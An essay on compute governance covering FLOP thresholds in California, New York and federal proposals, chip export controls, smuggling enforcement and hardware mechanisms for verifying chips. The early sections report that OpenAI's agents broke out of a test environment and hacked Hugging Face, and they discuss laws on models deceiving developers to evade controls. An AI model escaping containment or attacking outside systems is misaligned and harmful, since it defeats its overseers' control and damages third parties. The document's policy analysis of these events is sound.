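In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, most new models from one of the three leading American developers were not "frontier models" under California, New York or Illinois law, though they could still exceed the European threshold.

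Developers rarely publish the figures an outsider would need to check such a statement, but it is believable. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by half about every 16 months. If that rate also held for language models, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would have taken about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Developers can also spend more compute on each answer instead of on training.

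The effect on Anthropic is limited because a company counts as a frontier developer if any one of its models passes the threshold. It then has to publish a safety framework and meet the other duties that apply to the company as a whole. For a model below the threshold, it avoids only the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report at release. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would avoid both sets of duties.

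McCandlish also cited a California review of incidents that fell outside the law. In the best-known case, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

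This had to do with how the law defines an incident, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed it. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. Breaking into another company's computers normally causes neither, which is probably why the state read the law as it did. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

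Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047. That bill defined a safety incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. Under that definition, lawyers could at least have argued over whether the Hugging Face hack qualified.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general has since sued the company over its agents' hacking that summer.

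### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic proposed a lower threshold for federal law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would count as a frontier model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it.

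David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the figure the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies. He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and said the cost of complying would favour richer laboratories over small ones.

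Sacks's figure and McCandlish's are compatible because a company may train one or two very large models a year and release several smaller ones, so the largest can be near 10^27 while most are below 10^26. The two men were also answering different questions. Sacks asked which models are at the frontier, and 10^25 is clearly below it now, since GPT-4 passed that level in 2023. The case for a lower threshold is that a model can be dangerous without being among the largest.

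Sacks has a point about cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and the price of computation halves roughly every two years. A start-up can afford that after one good funding round. GovAI's median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, so the lower threshold would cover about twice as many. But developers who sell in Europe already face duties at 10^25, so not all of the burden would be new.

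A revenue test would answer most of this objection. If Congress combined a threshold of 10^25 with the states' $500 million revenue test, the law would cover Anthropic's smaller models and spare nearly every start-up the heavier duties. But it would also spare a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but regulators would have to define and audit spending on AI, which is harder than checking total revenue.

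Another approach is to regulate models by what they can do, as Biden's order partly did. A capability test would cover a small model that was good at designing pathogens but not a large harmless one. But, as Heim and Koessler had pointed out, such a test comes too late to require good security during training. A developer that spends only an afternoon on standard questions may also miss abilities that a week of expert probing can bring out.

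Rules that apply to whole companies avoid both problems. Once a company qualifies, its safety practices have to cover everything it builds, including unreleased models, and nobody needs to count the FLOP used for each one. The Hugging Face hack supports this approach because it began inside a company's own testing. SB 53 partly takes this approach by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using frontier models internally. Somebody still has to decide which companies qualify, and Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices California has to make early, which will shape its approach for years.

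In practice these methods work best together. Anthropic's draft used compute to select models and then a standard of harm to decide what the government could do about them. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

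Sacks objected to the way the draft selected models. Safety advocates were much angrier about the provisions that followed. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it arguably made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino was offering to fix details without acknowledging the central problem.

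A law with a lower threshold but weak powers could cover more models and still do less about each one. The threshold is easy to compare across bills, which may be why it gets so much attention, but it does not measure how strict a law is.

### Adoption and durability

By the end of 2024, the chip controls, the executive order and the EU's AI Act could all be counted as policy successes for compute governance. Two years later, the executive order was no longer in force. The chip controls remained, but an exception had been added for one of the chips they were written to stop, and that exception was then halted. Only the AI Act's threshold still worked roughly as intended, and the Act was the only one of the three that a legislature had passed.

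Executive action had made early influence easier, but it also let the next president cancel Biden's order with a signature and let BIS suspend the Diffusion Rule with a press release. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that Commerce issued the 132-page November 2026 rule without prior notice and comment, and a later administration, or this one after another summit, could undo it just as quickly. Chip legislation would make the controls harder to reverse, and Representative Michael McCaul expects both parties to support it in the next Congress.

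State laws are harder to repeal, but Congress could override them with a weaker national law. Safety advocates reacted strongly to Anthropic's draft in large part because of this risk. Hashim feared that passing a weak bill while Congress was paying attention would prevent a stronger one later.

Chip policy has had at least six major decisions since 2022, and most of them reopened a question that an earlier one had seemed to settle. Someone who missed the October 2022 rule could still have worked on the 2023 revision, the Diffusion Rule or the limits on renting. This affects how to judge the early claim that AI policy was neglected, because being early mattered less, and having people who stayed with the subject mattered more, than if there had been one decision with one deadline.

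Staying in one job is difficult in a field this small. *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, five of whom had changed jobs by the time it appeared, with new employers including Anthropic, the State of California and Coefficient Giving. These moves spread expertise to places that need it, but the people who know why a threshold has its present value may be working elsewhere when a government decides to change it. BIS has asked for comments by 19 January 2027 on the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, which perhaps a few dozen people outside the industry are equipped to assess.

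## The gaps that remained: enforcement, verification and ready standards

BIS can enforce the limits in its November 2026 rule only if it knows where advanced chips are, who is using them and how many each customer has. A February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues is a good baseline for judging how much of this a government could find out. It describes twelve ways to govern AI through compute and states plainly which already existed.

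The twelve fall under three capacities: visibility (seeing who is developing and using advanced AI), allocation (influencing who gets compute) and enforcement of the rules.

| Capacity | In use or ordered by early 2024 | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public data; reports on very large training runs | An international register of AI chips; ways to check a customer's work without exposing it |
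| Allocation | Public supercomputers; computing time for academics | An international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre |
| Enforcement | Export controls | Chips that limit or refuse certain work |

Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and offered their examples as ideas to investigate. In one, a small processor on each AI chip holds a signed digital licence, which a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. In another, a very large training run can't start until several parties approve it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

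They also worried about the risks such tools would create if they worked. Hackers or a misaligned AI system might use a remote off-switch to disable computers that people's safety depends on. A regulator that held every developer's compute figures would be an obvious target for spies, and an employee who left it for a company could take valuable knowledge with them. Giving several parties a veto over training runs stops any one of them from acting alone, but it also gives each of them great power over everyone else's research.

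Their main safeguard was to leave ordinary computing unregulated. By their estimate, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule could cover them without affecting personal laptops. In a shorter summary, Heim and colleagues added that "some things are better ungoverned". The people who described these tools disagreed about which of them, if any, would be desirable, so an unbuilt tool is not always a neglected one.

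### Following chips after the sale

BIS can use licences to control who buys a chip, but it can't use them to find out where the chip is a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls are designed on the assumption that a government can check how buyers use chips after the sale and notice when chips pass through third countries. The controls themselves don't give a government the means to do either.

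Researchers saw the enforcement problem almost at once. In November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, CSIS published a paper calling for better enforcement technology. In 2023 several members of the small compute governance community wrote about smuggling, and some proposed a register to record each transfer of an AI chip from the factory onwards.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's counts to illustrate the scale of the task. Out of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has matched about 15% of the chips to a particular building, though it looked only for large sites.

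By these figures, one chip in a thousand is about 20,000 chips, which is enough for a serious training cluster. A control that worked 99.9% of the time could therefore still fail at its purpose if the missing chips ended up together. The figures are not an estimate of smuggling, since Chinese companies bought many of their chips legally, including the H20, and most of the smaller owners are presumably ordinary businesses.

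BIS has had to do this work while its budget was in dispute. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes a growing bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties for violations rose while government training and outreach slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

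That trade-off is questionable for AI chips. Exporters do most of the checking, because they meet the customer and BIS usually doesn't. Heavier penalties give them a reason to check carefully, but a small distributor that doesn't understand a 132-page rule may break it accidentally. Training is the cheapest way to prevent that.

Money may not have been the main obstacle in the most important cases. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported former officials' claims that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. Weeks later, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. These are allegations by insiders against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies.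 They don't contradict the rise in penalties, which covers every kind of controlled export. Lutnick was due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

If the allegations are true, extra investigators at BIS would have produced more cases, but the same officials could have stopped those too. Researchers had mostly treated enforcement as a capacity problem that staff and technology could solve. These help little when an agency's leaders don't want violations found, although a case would be harder to suppress if other agencies and Congress could also read the record.

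### Checking where a chip is

A location check could supply part of that record. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

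Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing or Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The method can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but if the reply is late or never comes, someone has to check in person. It also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it doesn't help with chip rentals.

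The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including location signals and periodic audits of the buyer's site.

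Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, raises two objections that seem sound. First, "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. Second, the deadline is long for such a fast-moving technology. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027, more than five years after the first chip controls.

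The bill also calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so Commerce can demand location checks but probably not a technology that still needs years of research. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers of chips within a foreign country, so a chip already installed abroad would seem to fall outside it unless it changes hands or moves.

The main argument over the bill has been whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia, one of its members, had apparently told Representative Bill Foster in private that it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster described the reaction of the company's representatives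 as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and it didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Still, Foster was describing technical discussions with the people who would have to build the feature, which makes his account better evidence than a trade association's letter against the bill.

If Foster is right, location checks stayed unused because nobody who could have built them had a reason to. Customers gain nothing from a chip that reports its location, and a seller who adds the feature risks losing them to a rival who doesn't, so only a law or a licence condition can create demand.

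That law was close by early December 2026. Congressional leaders had been trying since at least July to add three chip bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections at the time. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the bills needed before joining the package, and that Congress was expected to release the text within days. One of the other bills would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

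### Checking what a chip did

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addressed the harder question of how a developer could prove what its chips had computed. In outline, the chips keep secure logs of their work, which the developer later shows to inspectors. The inspectors can rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match. They also need a register of chips, because the logs would not reveal a forbidden run on a chip they didn't know about.

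Random checks reduce the work of inspection. Suppose one log entry in a hundred comes from a training run that the developer didn't declare. If inspectors check 300 entries at random, the chance that they miss every undeclared one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The same 300 checks are enough for ten thousand entries or ten million, so the method could work for the largest data centres. But each check must reliably expose a false entry, and rerunning the logged work may mean showing inspectors code and data that a company would never give a rival. Sastry and colleagues thought that existing ways of monitoring computing work were probably too intrusive for an agreement between countries.

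Metering is a simpler idea. A meter on the chip counts operations and, in some designs, stops the chip when the count reaches a limit. Ansari compares three ways to build one.

- **Many small blocks.** Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each hold an allowance, which falls as the chip works. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but they lie exposed across the whole chip.
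- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a sealed case watches all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but everything depends on one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations so that engineers can find faults. Using these counters would be cheapest. They would also be the easiest to tamper with, because ordinary low-level software can reach them.

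Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers are cooperative, and the sealed processor for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. He proposes that tampering with the hardware should leave evidence, rather than that it should be impossible. Nuclear inspectors aim for roughly the same standard.

### Twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale

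Location checks and meters are two of many proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms. Ansari identified 20 and graded each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. He based the grades on publicly known engineering progress as of April 2026 and chose the more cautious grade where sources disagreed. The five mechanisms for monitoring compute span most of these grades.

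| Method | What a government could learn | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now | Covers one provider at a time and misses privately owned chips |
| Classifying workloads | Whether the chips were training an AI model | Deployable now where customers cooperate | Little testing against customers who want to mislead it |
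| Customer identity checks | Who was renting | Near-term | Providers don't pool their records |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are | Deployable now for rough detection | Climate models and other heavy computing look similar |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Researchers have used measurements such as power and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But they did so under cooperative conditions, and 95% would be too low for automatic penalties. If 1% of the jobs in a data centre are AI training, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about every kind of job will flag about five other jobs for each training job it correctly identifies.

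Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most, such as meters, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would then take four years to replace enough of the old ones. If the companies began in January 2027, that replacement would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If they had begun in April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed security features for AI chips, it would have been complete between late 2025 and early 2028.

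More researchers can't shorten the replacement period, because it depends on how fast data centres buy new chips. These mechanisms are practical to introduce because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but Ansari also warns that this concentration may not last as long as the work would take.

He blames the slow progress partly on the fact that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all of the proposals without looking closely at the engineering, while hardware engineers rarely thought about governance. That is a little unfair to Heim, who is an engineer, but other engineers have noticed the same thing. Ma and Forzani (2026) note in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that enforcement ideas remain largely policy proposals, and they have simulated a way to slow an AI chip on command.

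Some private money is available, including from Jaan Tallinn, but a grant to a think tank can't get a circuit added to Nvidia's next chip unless Nvidia wants it or a government requires it. No American bill came close to requiring one before the Chip Security Act.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

A treaty would also have to deal with chips outside monitored data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the job into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that their owners haven't declared. They use these tasks to sort the measures in eight detailed proposals for international agreements.

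| Task | Kinds of measure proposed | Does it still work as the compute limit falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping monitored sites within the rules | 15 | Yes, but at greater cost |
| Controlling new chips | 11 | Mostly, until small secret chip factories become practical |
| Finding undeclared chips | 8 | No |

Two of the eight proposals contain no measure for finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on monitored sites and give the other tasks less attention. The counts depend on how one groups the measures, so the gap between 15 and 8 is only suggestive. It is more striking that finding undeclared chips gets less attention even though it is harder. In the worst case, inspectors can make a monitored site safe by turning off the power, but they can't do this at a site they haven't found.

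Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts runs roughly 10,000 H100s. At a third of full speed, that many chips would take about 35 days to perform 10^25 operations and almost a year to perform 10^26. Satellite searches are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit of 10^26 than one of 10^25. The November 2026 rule on renting starts at about 760 H100s, few enough for satellites to miss, so BIS will have to rely on company records and informants to enforce it.

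Better algorithms make the problem worse every year, because they let a smaller site do the work of a larger one. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the measures are technically possible. Politics would add difficulties, since a country that suspects its rival of hiding chips may itself refuse inspections.

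### Standards that a government could adopt

The remaining gap is more about rules than hardware. In June 2026, three researchers who have worked at OpenAI publicly disagreed about what the safety community had given governments. Joshua Achiam said the community had failed to provide usable standards for releasing models. Adrien Ecoffet partly defended the community, and Shavit argued for compute thresholds.

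A release standard has to specify which models to examine, how to test them and what result should stop a release. Researchers offered governments compute thresholds for choosing the models, but much less on what result should stop a release, and on this point Achiam's complaint is largely justified. Under California's SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework. Anthropic's draft federal bill set out how much harm a model must threaten before the government could block it, but a tester would still have to decide what score on which test predicts such harm. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, with no legal pass mark.

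A careful scientist might reasonably decline to name a pass mark, because setting one requires the forecasts of particular abilities that Hooker had found lacking, and a test that is too easy this year may be too hard to interpret the next. But governments didn't wait for a well-justified number, as the spread of the 10^26 threshold shows. If the field holds back until it is sure, lawmakers will use whatever figure is ready, chosen by somebody less careful.

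Even the compute thresholds lack a proper method of measurement. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues were still recommending the pilot study of compute measurement that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had proposed in 2020. They compared it to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether their instruments could measure each other's nuclear explosions. Brundage and Avin worked on both papers, and five of the 2024 paper's authors were at OpenAI, which had many training runs that a pilot could have measured.

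The thresholds therefore depend on what companies report about themselves. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check those reports. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold but gives no formula for doing so. Proposals also differ on where to set the threshold. One group of researchers wants Europe to raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic's draft would have lowered the US threshold to 10^25.

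Secrecy explains some of this. Leading laboratories have become less willing to publish how they train their models, and even inside a company only a small group may know the details. Outsiders can't easily calibrate a standard when they have to guess the models' size. Laboratories also have good reasons not to tell rivals how much compute a result took, so they would probably join a pilot only if a regulator or a trusted third party kept the figures confidential.

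The lack of government demand explains more. After January 2025, no US federal agency was required to collect reports on training runs, so there was no federal regulator to adopt a better reporting standard. The EU did need detailed rules and asked for them by a set date, and Anderljung and other researchers helped write a Code of Practice.

### Whether the gaps are neglected or too hard

A count of everyone in a field can hide a shortage in one part of it. Suppose 36 people in a field write about policy and four design hardware. One more person adds 2.5% to the field as a whole, but another policy writer adds 2.8% to the policy work, while another engineer adds 25% to the hardware work, nine times as much. If the two kinds of work matter equally, the engineer adds more value unless a 1% rise in effort achieves less than a ninth as much in hardware as in policy.

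The opposing view is that hardware falls below that line, and that few people work on it because sensible people tried and gave up. This would be convincing if capable teams had spent years on these problems without progress. But that hardly describes the compute measurement pilot, which needs no new science and which OpenAI's own staff recommended twice. Location checks also don't look intractable if Nvidia really did tell Foster that it could build them.

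The objection is stronger for metering. An independent researcher can design a meter on paper but can't put it into a chip, so one more person outside the industry may well achieve less than a ninth as much there as in policy. An engineer at a chip company with permission to build a prototype could easily achieve more than that fraction. The estimate of 18 months to four years is for an expensive project that people already know how to approach.

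People also can't move freely between the parts of the field. If it has too many policy analysts and too few chip designers, the analysts can't fill the gap, and hiring more of them doesn't help. Funders who counted a few dozen people in compute governance and decided that the area was well covered would have missed this, as would a career adviser who recommended the whole area equally to a lawyer and a hardware engineer.

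However, a count of people in the field leaves out those best placed to close some of these gaps. Nvidia's engineers could probably do more for location checks in a year than all the think tanks combined. Location checks are neglected in the sense that few independent researchers work on them, but the label is misleading if it suggests that the solution is more independent researchers.

Finding undeclared chips is the gap most likely to be truly intractable, because small sites look like ordinary buildings however many people study them. But the difficulty also depends on what governments do beforehand. If every new chip were registered when it left the factory, a later search would have to cover only the chips made before the register began. Epoch already can't trace about 3.4 million chips outside China to a major owner, and each year of sales without a register adds to the number that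 inspectors would have to find.
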